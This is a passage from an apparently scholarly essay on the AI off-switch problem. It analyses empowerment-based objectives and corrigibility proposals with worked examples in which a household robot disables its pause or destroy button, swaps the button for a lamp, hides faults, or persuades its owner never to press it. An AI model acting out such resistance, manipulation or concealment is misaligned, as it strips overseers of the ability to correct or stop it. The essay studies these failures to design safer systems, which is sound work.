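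Letting both people pause the robot removes most of the problem, as it did in the four-person household. If the operator has 10 bits of other power, the limit with $\xi = 1$ rises from 1/768 to about 1/3.

### Bystanders who lose power

These calculations assume that the robot's objective includes everyone affected. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what happens to people that objective leaves out. They built small gridworlds with an AI assistant and two simulated humans, a user and a bystander. Each human wanted to reach a goal square, and neither one's success prevented the other's. The assistant didn't know either goal. It learned by trial and error to increase only the user's empowerment, or one of three related measures of the user's options.

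In one grid, the user starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant learned to push the box into a hallway, which freed the user but trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside, but nothing in its objective rewarded it for leaving the hallway clear. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues found that the bystander lost power in all four example grids, under all four measures.

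They then varied the positions of the key and goal in the first grid to make 110 layouts. An assistant maximizing the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user reached the goal less often than with an assistant that served only the user.

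The 106 out of 110 isn't a general rate, because the researchers designed the original layout by hand, with a narrow passage and a trapped user, and they point out that the effect needs such a bottleneck. Their joint objective was also a plain sum, so it didn't test Heitzig and Potham's aversion to inequality. None of the grids contained an off-switch.

The freezing result still raises a concern about shutdown. Suppose the bystander is a technician who can stop the assistant, and the assistant's objective counts only its user. The technician's control adds nothing to that objective, while a shutdown would end the assistant's help to the user. The assistant would have a reason to keep the technician away from the switch, even if its objective has no self-term.

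### Making the AI plan for its own breakdown

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down. The designer adds a fixed chance at each step that the robot stops acting, temporarily or for good. The robot then has to take into account what people can do without it. Heitzig and Potham recommend a breakdown rate greater than $1-\gamma$, but don't work out the effect on the buttons.

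Suppose the robot assumes a chance $b$ of breaking down permanently at each step, which would leave the owner with the same power as if they had destroyed it. A press of the destroy button now costs the owner only the help that the robot would have given before breaking down anyway. In the condition for the destroy button, this replaces the discount factor $\gamma$ with

$$g = \gamma(1-b)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, which is exactly on the boundary of the recommended range, $g = 0.9801$. For an owner who never uses the pause button, a robot that adds up bits leaves the destroy button working when $q\,g\,(1+d) < 1-g$. The tolerable $q$ therefore roughly doubles. The effect is larger at longer horizons:

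| Discount factor | Largest $q$, no breakdown ($d = 10$) | Largest $q$, $b = 0.01$ ($d = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00092 | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 0.000091 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0000091 | 0.00093 |

With the hedge, the tolerable $q$ never falls below about 0.0009, however long the horizon, because a robot that expects to last about 100 steps has only about 100 steps of usefulness to lose. This works only if the breakdowns are permanent. If the robot assumes only that it will be out of action a tenth of the time, destroying it still deprives the owner of something at every later step, and the tolerable $q$ shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

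The hedge also discourages the robot from making itself indispensable. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, about half the weight in the robot's calculation falls on the time after it breaks down. In the kitchen example, refitting would now lower the owner's average power from 4.3 bits to 3.5, so the robot leaves the kitchen alone. The owner loses some help as a result, since the refitted kitchen would have been better for as long as the robot lasted.

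The hedge makes almost no difference for the pause button, because a pause causes no long-term loss. With $d = 10$, it raises the limit on $p$ only from 0.101 to 0.102. The hedge also doesn't correct an inflated estimate of $d$. A robot that believes it adds 30 bits when it actually adds 10 will still tolerate only about a third as many presses of the destroy button as it should.

The robot must also keep assuming a breakdown rate that may be false. If it can lower the rate after ten years without a fault, the protection weakens just as its owner has come to rely on the robot. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in a model of people's own choices. The risk that AI will fail keeps people from depending on it completely, but if failures are rare, people keep too little independence to control it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced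 AI* considers a different way people could lose an AI's help. If the AI's main goal is to shut itself down, people may come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it succeeds.

### Making the AI plan for its own corruption

In Heitzig and Potham's second hedge, the robot assumes that it may one day turn against people and start minimizing their power. They calculate this by reversing the sign of human power while the robot is corrupted, and reversing the sign of the long-run score $L$ when the robot moves between the healthy and corrupted states. The two reversals are meant to cancel, so that the healthy robot predicts what it would do if corrupted but still judges the result by human power.

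They don't cancel with the formula as written. For a person whose power stays at $P$ forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, the long-run score is $P - \log_2 100$, or about $P - 6.6$. While the robot is corrupted, the score is $-P - 6.6$, and reversing its sign gives $P + 6.6$. Every corrupted future therefore looks about 13.3 bits better than it should, and the hedge would make the robot prefer the worst of the following three outcomes. A future in which a corrupted robot leaves its owner with no power scores 6.6, while one in which a healthy robot gives them 5 bits scores $-1.6$, and one in which they have destroyed the robot and have 3 bits scores $-3.6$.

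The designer can fix this problem, which Heitzig and Potham don't mention, by multiplying the sum over time by $1-\gamma$. The constant then disappears, and the three futures score 0, 5 and 3. The healthy robot's ordinary choices stay the same.

With this repair, the hedge gives the robot a reason to want a working destroy button, since its owner would be better off without it if it became corrupted. But in the button model, an active robot can disable either button whenever the owner doesn't press first, and a corrupted robot would do so as soon as it could. Suppose the owner has 3 bits alone and none under a corrupted robot. With $\gamma = 0.999$, they would lose about 3,000 bits if they couldn't stop the robot, but only about 6 if they stopped it within two steps. A robot that accounted for this possibility would therefore want a switch that it couldn't disable later.

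## Whether the measure captures real control of the switch

A robot could preserve all of its owner's measured power and still leave the owner with little control over the robot. In the button model, a working pause button adds one bit to that measure, but so does any other independent yes-or-no choice, such as whether a lamp is on.

### An off-switch and a lamp switch

The two switches count equally because of a condition Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, which says that a person's power depends on how attainable their goals are, not on what those goals are. "Robot off" and "lamp on" therefore count the same if the owner can attain each with certainty.

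Suppose the kitchen wall has one free circuit, and the robot can wire it to a pause button or to a lamp. As before, the owner has 5 bits with the robot and 3 without it, would pause it 5% of the time, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot adds up the owner's bits, the pause button gives a discounted total of 590. The lamp gives 600, because the owner gains the same bit and never loses the robot's help. A lamp with four settings would give 700. The pause button can't score higher than the simplest lamp as long as the owner has more bits with the robot than without it.

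If there is room for both, the total is 690, so a robot that maximises human power would install the lamp and keep the button.

The swap becomes a bigger problem if designers use human power as a limit on what the robot may do. Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could pursue another objective, such as assisting one particular person, as long as human power doesn't fall in the long run. A robot that would do its main job better without interruptions could then cut the wire to the pause button and fit a lamp to make up the missing bit. In one version of the rule, an action is permissible only if expected future power is at least what it would be if power stayed at its present level forever. With the numbers above, the present level is 6 bits, which gives a total of 600. Fitting the lamp meets that total exactly, but keeping the pause button falls short because the owner is expected to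 use it.

### Giving the switch extra weight

A designer could respond by giving more weight to goals that require the robot to be off. Suppose the designer fixes these weights, rather than letting the robot learn them, so that each "off" goal counts $W$ times as much as an "on" goal. A working switch then adds $\log_2(1+W)$ bits. With $W = 7$, it adds 3 bits, and an owner with a dependence gap of 10 bits could pause the robot about 30% of the time, up from 10%, before it disabled the button.

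But the extra weight applies whenever the robot is off, whether or not the owner chose it. After permanent shutdown, "robot off" counts as an outcome the owner has attained, so their measured power is $x + \log_2 W$. While the robot runs without a switch, their measured power is $y$. If $W$ is larger than $2^d$, permanent shutdown scores higher than running without a switch. Without the extra weight, the ventilator patient has 4 bits with the machine and 0 without it. With $W = 32$, the patient would score 4 bits on a ventilator with a broken switch and 5 bits after the machine stopped. If nobody could repair the switch, the AI would have a reason to turn off the ventilator.

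Giving "on" goals the same extra weight doesn't help, because the weight then multiplies every total equally and the switch is again worth one bit. No set of weights can make the choice between on and off worth more than one bit above the better of the two outcomes.

Changing the goal set works somewhat better. If the pause button has a dial with seven durations, and the designer counts each as a separate goal, the owner has eight options, including leaving the robot on, and the dial counts for 3 bits. Destroying the robot doesn't attain all seven goals at once, so the ventilator problem doesn't arise. But removing one setting lowers this by only $\log_2(8/7) \approx 0.19$ bits, and the robot would remove the longest pause first if that pause deprived the owner of the most help. The lamp could also have a dial, so someone would have to decide that durations of shutdown matter and levels of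 brightness don't. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure so that the robot would need as few such judgements as possible.

### What the robot counts

The pause button's one bit also depends on a modelling choice. In Proposition 10, Heitzig and Potham specify by hand the goals that concern the robot, which cover every combination of paused or unpaused with destroyed or not. Their general theory requires only that every state of the world belongs to at least one goal. The goals "tea on the table" and "no tea on the table" together satisfy this condition, but neither concerns the robot.

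With such a set, the switch has no value in itself. Pausing the robot still takes away its help with the tea, so the robot disables the switch if there is any chance the owner will use it.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that a badly chosen goal set can distort the measure, for instance when some goals have many more variations than others. In an appendix they suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the set. This guarantees that at least one goal has the robot off, provided the description of the state includes whether the robot is running. But a detailed description can also leave the switch with almost no value under the measure. Suppose the owner can send the running robot to any of 50 positions, and each position is a separate state. Adding an "off" state raises the number of options from 50 to 51, which is worth 0.03 bits.

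A coarse description causes a different error. If the robot's model doesn't record whether the wire to the switch is intact, cutting the wire appears to change nothing. The robot would then cut it for any small benefit, such as a spare length of cable for the lamp, even without aiming to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham list the world model's level of detail and the choice of goals among the places where "wishful thinking" could enter. Salge and Polani's version counts only effects that people can sense, so the owner of a remote AI gains no measured power from being able to stop it unless stopping it changes something they can sense.

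The calculation may also end before the switch takes effect. If a robot takes ten steps to shut down safely, a three-step measure of the owner's empowerment gives the switch no value. Goal-attainment power has no fixed cut-off, but the human discount factor $\gamma_h$ similarly reduces the value of a slow switch. With $\zeta = 2$, a switch that takes five steps to work is worth 0.93 bits when $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and 0.0014 bits when $\gamma_h = 0.5$.

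This makes one of the earlier remedies less attractive. A human discount factor of 0.5, which models the owner as impatient, stopped the robot from ignoring most stop commands, but it would also lead the robot to disable a slow switch. The problem is especially bad when the robot itself looks far ahead. With $d = 2$, such a robot would disable a pause button that took five steps to work if it expected to be off for more than about a minute a day.

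### A button that works and that nobody presses

All these errors can lead the robot to disable the switch, which an inspector could discover. Influence over the owner is harder to detect. The button model uses fixed values for $p$ and $q$, the chances that the owner wants the robot paused or destroyed. A real household robot can change both by talking to its owner and choosing what to show them.

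In the case where the owner has 5 bits with the robot and 3 without it, and $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the robot's best policy was to disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, for a total of 5,900. If it could persuade the owner never to press either button, it could leave both working and get 7,000, because the owner would have the extra bit from each button at every step and the robot would never be off.

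The robot would prefer to leave the destroy button working even if it could only lower $q$ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000. It would also be willing to cut the owner's household outcomes from 32 to about 15 if that meant it would never be switched off, because the difference between 7,000 and 5,900 is 1.1 bits per step. These figures extend the button model and aren't from Heitzig and Potham's paper.

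The penalty score doesn't remove this incentive. With $c = 1$ and $d = 10$, a robot whose owner pauses it every night would disable the pause button. Talking the owner into leaving the robot on overnight would incur half the penalty of disabling the button, because the owner would keep the extra bit.

Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot might manipulate people. They describe a robot that gives people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would leave them all less able to attain their goals. Accurate beliefs could do this in a shortage, if people hoard food only because they expect others to hoard it. In their conclusion they list "strategic manipulation of human beliefs" among the possible effects of their objective, and defend it on the same grounds as the robot's refusals to be switched off.

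Some kinds of deception about the switch would lower measured power. Suppose two people must turn their keys together to stop an AI, and the AI convinces each that the other will refuse. Neither would then turn a key, even if both wanted the AI off, so "AI off" becomes harder to attain and the human term falls. A robot that hides the switch also lowers its owner's measured power, but one that hides the scorched saucepan does not.

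A richer goal set could catch some of this. The owner might have the goal "the robot is off if it has burned anything". They need to know about the saucepan to attain this goal, so hiding the saucepan would reduce their power. But this would be one goal among many, and the robot would weigh the small loss against the much larger gain from staying on. Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalising the robot for differences between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and its own predictions. That would discourage the lie about the two keys, but it doesn't cover beliefs about the saucepan.

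### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The definition of control in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes whether people ask for shutdown when they should. It covers a single exchange. The AI acts first and may influence the person. The person then asks for shutdown or doesn't, the AI decides whether to comply, and the person ends up with some utility $U$, where zero is a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant.

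Obedience means that a request always leads to shutdown:

$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

Here $H=0$ is a request for shutdown, and $S=0$ means the AI and any agents it has created have shut down. The "do" means the AI would comply even with a request the person would never normally make.

A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever they can expect to be better off that way, given the information $i$ that they have:

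$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

$U_{S=0}$ is the utility the person would get if the AI shut down. They may ask more often than they need to. The AI's behaviour affects how vigilant the person is, so the AI has to act in a way that keeps them vigilant.

Caution means that shutdown would leave the person at or above the neutral level on average, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. Carey and Everitt include it because an obedient AI with a vigilant user could still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that the user would be right never to ask for shutdown.

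Their first result is that the person's expected utility with a shutdown instructable AI is never below zero. If shutdown would be better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as they would after shutdown, and caution means that their expected utility after shutdown is at least zero.

Carey and Everitt compare this with two other properties:

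| Property | What it requires | What Carey and Everitt prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown alignment | The AI shuts down whenever a vigilant person would have to ask, whether or not anyone asks | With caution, expected utility is at least zero |
| Non-obstruction | The person does at least as well as they would after shutdown, even if their values and behaviour change | For changes that preserve vigilance, it is equivalent to obedience plus vigilance |

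Every shutdown instructable AI is also shutdown aligned. A shutdown aligned AI is shutdown instructable only if it is cautious, stays on in at least some cases, and controls its own shutdown. It must also be uncertain enough about the person's values that shutdown might be right whenever the person asks for it or isn't vigilant. Even then, it is sure to obey only the requests that actually arise.

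Carey and Everitt illustrate the gap between alignment and control with a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot shuts down whenever it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, their expected utility would be $-1$, compared with 0 after shutdown, so the chatbot fails non-obstruction. In another example, an AI manipulates a person and then obeys every request. The manipulation sometimes stops the person from asking for a shutdown they need, and their expected utility is $-1/4$, compared with 0 after shutdown.

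### Which conditions a human term meets

Obedience is the condition closest to the human term, because both depend on what would happen if the person wanted the AI off, however unlikely that is. But under the human term, an almost reliable switch scores almost as high as a perfect one. With $\zeta = 2$, a switch that fails one time in a hundred scores only 0.014 bits less than one that never fails. Carey and Everitt require certainty because, however rarely the robot disobeys, there are possible values under which those failures would outweigh everything else. The human term also rewards even imperfect obedience only if the robot finds the switch worth keeping, which depends on $p$, $q$ and $d$.

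Caution distinguishes two changes that the button model treats alike. If the robot raises the owner's power from 5 bits to 6 without affecting what they can do alone, the dependence gap widens but shutdown is no worse. If the owner's power without the robot falls from 3 bits to 1, as it did when the robot refitted the kitchen, shutdown becomes worse. Only the second change violates caution if the neutral level is the owner's original 3 bits. A human term can give the robot a reason to avoid that change, especially if the robot plans for its own breakdown, but doesn't require the robot to avoid it.

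The human term does nothing to ensure vigilance, and with $d$ above zero it rewards the robot for making people less likely to press the switch. The robot in Heitzig and Potham's model also can't check whether its owner is vigilant, because vigilance depends on what the owner wants.

However, vigilance as Carey and Everitt define it seems to allow a cautious AI to avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information in some cases, although they write that it can't. Suppose, in an example that isn't theirs, that a robot has a 90% chance of working well, for a utility of 10, and a 10% chance of a fault that would cause a utility of $-50$. Shutdown gives 0. An owner who can see the fault asks for shutdown in time and gets 9 on average. If the robot hides every fault, the owner can expect $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ from leaving it on. That is better than 0, so an owner who never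 asks for shutdown counts as vigilant. The robot would obey if asked, and shutdown would do no harm, so the robot meets all three conditions even though its owner gets 5 fewer units of utility on average than an owner who can see the fault.

Carey and Everitt accept that manipulation is possible when the AI also brings large enough benefits. Their example is an AI that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The guarantee is only that people do no worse than they would by shutting the AI down, not that they know everything they would want to know before deciding.

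Non-obstruction looks most like the human term, since both consider many things the person might want. Unlike non-obstruction, though, the human term adds goals together, so a gain on some can offset a loss on others. An owner whose robot has no switch has 5 bits of power, compared with 3 if the robot were shut down, so the human term is higher with the robot running. But an owner who wanted to be rid of the robot would do worse than if it were shut down, so the robot would fail non-obstruction however many lamps there were.

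## The case for protecting the off-switch separately

In the calculations so far, the household robot leaves its switch alone only when a sum of powers favours this. A long horizon, an owner who relies on the robot, or a spare lamp can reverse the result. Several researchers therefore treat shutdown as a separate problem and look for designs in which the AI accepts it regardless of the rest of its objective.

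In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) listed five requirements for such a design. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent a press, and it should not try to cause one. Any new AI systems it builds should obey the button too. Until someone presses the button, the AI should pursue its normal goal. They found no design that met all five.

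### Compensating the AI for shutdown

Suppose a designer gives the AI its normal objective $U_N$ until somebody presses the button, and a shutdown objective $U_S$ afterwards. If $U_S$ yields too little utility, the AI will give up some utility to prevent a press. If $U_S$ yields too much, the AI will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from Stuart Armstrong, sets the payment automatically. After a press, the AI receives $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is the action it took beforehand and

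$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The first part compensates the AI for everything it would have expected if no one pressed the off-switch, and the second takes away whatever it expected to gain from a press.

Suppose the robot's normal objective adds up its owner's power, which is 5 bits at every step while the robot runs. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the robot expects a total of 5,000 if nobody presses the off-switch. Let $U_S$ be 1 if the robot stops after a press and 0 if it carries on. Then $f$ is 4,999. After a press, stopping is worth 5,000 and carrying on is worth 4,999, so the robot stops. Before a press, it expects 5,000 whether or not someone will press the switch, so it is indifferent. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, $f$ rises to 49,999 and the robot is still indifferent. Because $f$ grows with the loss from being switched off, neither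 a long horizon nor a large dependence gap gives the robot a reason to resist.

Unfortunately, the robot is also indifferent to whether the switch works. Soares and colleagues prove that, before anyone presses the button, the AI behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would. It would therefore not make even a small sacrifice to keep the button working or to ensure that the machines it builds respond to it. For example, the household robot would cut the switch's wire if it needed a short piece of cable.

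Including human empowerment in the robot's objective could give it the missing reason to keep the buttons working, although none of these papers proposes the combination. Suppose the normal objective includes the two bits that the owner gets from working pause and destroy buttons. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever press either button expects 7 bits per step with both and 5 with neither, so it keeps both however far ahead it plans. It also gains nothing by talking the owner out of pressing. But it ignores what the owner could do without it, so it would refit the kitchen for its own arms, leaving the owner with 1 bit instead of 3 after a shutdown.

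Utility indifference can also give an AI a reason to have its button pressed when things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. The AI gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, so the AI expects 10 without a press. The compensation gives it 10 with a press as well, so it builds the arm. A more capable AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after every poor result, so that people would switch it off.

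They suggest that reasoning about the button with counterfactuals instead might fix this second fault. The neglect of the switch looks harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself.

### Why most useful agents care about the button

Utility indifference is an attempt to give the AI no preference about the button. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that explain why this is difficult. The first, which Thorstad restates, is that an agent with a preference about the button acts on it. The other two concern how often an agent will have such a preference and what it will give up to act on it.

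Consider an AI whose job is to discover facts. Among futures of the same length, it prefers those with more discoveries. Suppose it could make from 0 to 5 discoveries before either an early or a late shutdown. That makes 36 pairs of one early and one late future. If the AI always either ranks two futures or counts them as exactly equal, each early future can tie with at most one late future. The AI therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each preference gives it a reason to influence the button.

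A robot that adds up human power is an agent of this kind, since it assigns a number to every future and rarely gives two futures the same number. The theorem also assumes that the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Utility indifference violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The third theorem is about patience. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it will accept less now for more later. Thornley shows that a minimally patient agent whose preferences have no gaps will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. The effect of the horizon in the button model will therefore appear with almost any goal, not just human power, and a designer can't avoid it by making the agent impatient without also making it less useful.

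Thornley doubts that developers who trained an agent to dislike tampering with the button could become confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, since they can explain so little of what trained systems do.

His own proposal, agents with gaps in their preferences, relies on the difference between a gap and a tie. In a tie, the robot would be exactly indifferent between stopping today and stopping next year, so adding a clean hallway to the second future would make it prefer to stop next year. With a gap, even after the clean hallway was added, the robot would still have no preference about when it stops, however far ahead it looked and however much its owner relied on it.

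But like an indifferent robot, it would have no reason to repair a broken switch. Thornley doesn't count this as a failure, because his definition of the problem leaves out repairs, while that of Soares and colleagues includes them. He also concedes that a quick look at his theorems' conditions reveals no clear way to keep an agent both useful and under control by training it to violate one of them.

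### Deferring because the AI is unsure

Another approach gives the AI an incentive to let the person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the household robot wants to clear out the attic. There is an 80% chance that the boxes hold rubbish and the owner gains 5, and a 20% chance that they hold family photographs and the owner loses 10. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an owner who knows what is in the boxes and never makes a mistake, the owner will stop it only when there are photographs, so deferring is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. The robot gains 2 by deferring instead of acting at once, which equals the expected harm that the owner prevents.

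Now let the owner give the wrong answer with probability $e$. Write $G$ for the expected benefit, here 4, and $B$ for the expected harm, here 2. Waiting is worth $(1-e)G - eB$ and acting is worth $G - B$, so when $G$ is larger than $B$ the robot waits only if

$$e < \frac{B}{G+B}$$

| Case | $G$ | $B$ | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attic as described | 4 | 2 | 33% |
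| The robot is 98% sure the boxes are rubbish | 4.9 | 0.2 | 3.9% |
| The benefit is ten times as large | 40 | 2 | 4.8% |
| The robot is certain the boxes are rubbish | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The model of human error in *The Off-Switch Game* is more favourable to waiting, since people in it make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Even so, the robot's confidence and the person's unreliability weaken the case for deferring in the same way. In the paper's example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

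A longer horizon doesn't change the limit on $e$ if it multiplies the benefit and the harm by the same factor. But a robot that keeps learning about its owner moves from the first row of the table towards the last. A large dependence gap also lowers the limit, because it raises the benefit of keeping the robot running, so a mistaken press loses more.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot never does better by waiting if it assumes a fixed probability that the human will press the button, as the robot in the button model does. If the owner said yes 90% of the time regardless of what was in the boxes, waiting would be worth 1.8, less than the 2 from acting at once. The robot in the button model tolerates a button only because having the option to press it counts as human power.

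Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an AI that aims to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot aims to maximise the person's own utility. If the designers have misdescribed how to learn that utility, the robot may not treat a press of the off-switch as evidence of their mistake.

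### When the AI and the person know different things

An AI that knew its owner's preferences perfectly might still have a reason to wait, because the owner could know a fact that the AI doesn't. But if the AI knows something the owner doesn't, it may do better by not waiting, even if the owner never makes mistakes.

The following example isn't from any of these papers. The robot is about to serve a stew. It knows whether the stew contains nuts, and the owner knows whether the guest is allergic. All four combinations are equally likely, and serving the stew has these values for the owner:

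| | Guest not allergic | Guest allergic |
|---|---|---|
| No nuts | 3 | 3 |
| Nuts | 3 | −5 |

If the robot always waits, the owner stops it whenever the guest is allergic, because serving the stew would then be worth either 3 or −5, an average of −1. Always waiting is worth 1.5 on average. If the robot serves a nut-free stew without asking and waits only when there are nuts, the average is 2.25. So a robot that wants only what its perfectly rational owner wants will bypass the off-switch half the time.

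*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of situation in general. According to Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can weaken the AI's reason to wait. This can happen because waiting gives the person information. In the stew example, once the owner understands the robot's habit, the owner can infer from a request for approval that there are nuts.

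If the robot can tell the owner "no nuts" and the owner believes it, always waiting is also worth 2.25. But many advanced systems will know far more than they can explain in the time available, and an owner who suspects a fault has good reason not to believe them.

### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer could instead make deference a fixed priority, regardless of what the AI knows. Nayebi gives the AI five scores. In order of weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch in working order, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the ordinary task. The AI adds them up, but the weights are so unequal that the task score can't outweigh the safety scores.

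Salge and Polani rejected strict rankings of goals because a robot can nearly always find a tiny gain in its top-ranked goal. That problem is smaller here because each safety score has a maximum that the AI can reach. For example, once the robot has asked for approval, it can't become any more deferential in that round.

Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the five weights are 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1. The robot gets 73 for waiting and −73 for acting without approval, a difference of 146. It could gain at most 84 on truthfulness, 41 on irreversible effects and 20 on the task by acting without approval. These gains total 145, which is less than the 146 it would lose, so it waits.

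Nayebi proves in Theorem 1 that the best policy in a single round is always to wait, no matter how error-prone the person is or who has better information. The robot with the stew would wait even when there were no nuts, and would tell the owner there were none if it could. A large dependence gap doesn't change this, because it affects only the task score, which has a limit.

Long horizons are another matter. Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds, but only if each of three safety margins is larger than

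$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5)$$

where $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ are the weights and $B$ is now the limit on the task score. The smallest margin can't exceed $\alpha_4$. Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the four safety weights, the bracket is larger than $4\alpha_4$. The condition therefore requires $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which means that $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. A robot with that discount factor gives the entire future an eighth of the weight of the present step. Even then, the theorem's bound on the chance of failure over ten rounds multiplies the AI's errors by more than 400 million. Nayebi mentions neither limit.

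The problem may be in the design as well as the proof. Under Nayebi's definition, the robot seems to stop earning the deference score once it is shut down. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the weights above, deferring in every future round is worth about 7,200. Acting without approval, disabling the switch, lying about it and causing irreversible damage would together lower the robot's score by at most 321 in the present round. A robot that expected its owner to press the button next could gain by doing all four and then going back to asking for permission. Nayebi's weights rank the scores within each round, but the scores from enough future rounds can outweigh those from any single round. A designer might fix this by continuing to award the deference score after a shutdown that the owner asked for, a form of the compensation used in utility indifference.

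Soares and colleagues object more generally to adding penalties for bad behaviour. They argue that an AI that has a reason to mislead people but is penalised for deception will look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. Nayebi argues that each score makes up for gaps in the others, so a statement that is true but misleading would still lose points if it led towards an irreversible result. Whether that works depends on how well developers can measure such effects, and Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

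### Making control of the AI the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes removing the task from the AI's objective. The AI's only goal would be to empower a designated person, the principal, to understand, guide, correct and control it. It would do a task such as laundry only because the principal told it to.

Potham also co-authored the button model, and both proposals are framed as empowering people, but they reward different things. Heitzig and Potham's robot would use the one free circuit on the kitchen wall for a lamp. The AI in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* would use it for the pause button, because it values only its principal's control over the AI itself. It would also give no weight to anyone else's power.

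In an example that Potham and Harms wrote for training such an AI, the AI finds the refrigerator door open. It shuts the door because spoilage can't be undone, whereas the principal can easily warm the food later if they wanted it warm. Then it tells the principal what it did. It acts to keep a possible mistake correctable, without considering how many meals the principal could choose from.

They say that the AI would preserve itself only as the principal's tool, and that a shutdown command would immediately override this self-preservation, but they give no formula that implies either claim. If a designer wrote the goal as a sum of the principal's control over time, the AI would have the same reason to ignore a shutdown command as the robot whose owner has just said "stop".

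Another of their training examples, in which the principal asks for drawings of cats, contains an answer. A foolish AI might decide that disobeying would leave the principal's power to correct it intact, since that power has nothing to do with cats. A wiser one would recognise that commands are part of that power, and that refusing "even just once" takes some of it away. This is a judgement about whole policies, and on the earlier figures the best policy for preserving a stop command was to obey it about one time in eight. The AI therefore has to take "once" literally and treat every refusal as a failure, without weighing it against the control the principal might exercise later.

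The dependence gap doesn't affect deference on these terms. If a hospital is the principal and orders the AI to stop a patient's ventilator, the AI might ask for confirmation because the step is irreversible, but it would then obey. The patient's wishes would count only if the hospital had told the AI to respect them.

The main objection is that such an AI will also serve bad principals. Potham and Harms accept this, and one of their examples classifies an AI that refuses to write a Holocaust-denial pamphlet as not corrigible. They propose to deal with misuse through certification and legal liability for principals, and technical limits on what the AI will do regardless of who commands it. But a limit that forbade switching off a ventilator would bring back a case in which the AI refuses to stop, and somebody would have to decide how many such cases to allow.

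The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It offers a hopeful conjecture that an AI trained roughly towards this goal would try to get better at pursuing it, because a principal can correct an AI more easily if the AI helps. It proposes testing the training methods on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

### Human power as a limit on the AI

The rule that let the robot replace its pause button with a lamp, by requiring only that human power hold its present level in the long run, can also be tested on shutdown itself. Heitzig and Potham write it as

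$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

They don't say how it would apply to the off-switch. Suppose one person has $y$ bits while the AI runs and would have $x$ bits forever after a permanent shutdown. If we ignore the value of the switch itself, the factor $1/(1-\gamma_r)$ appears on both sides and cancels, so the rule reduces to $x \ge y$.

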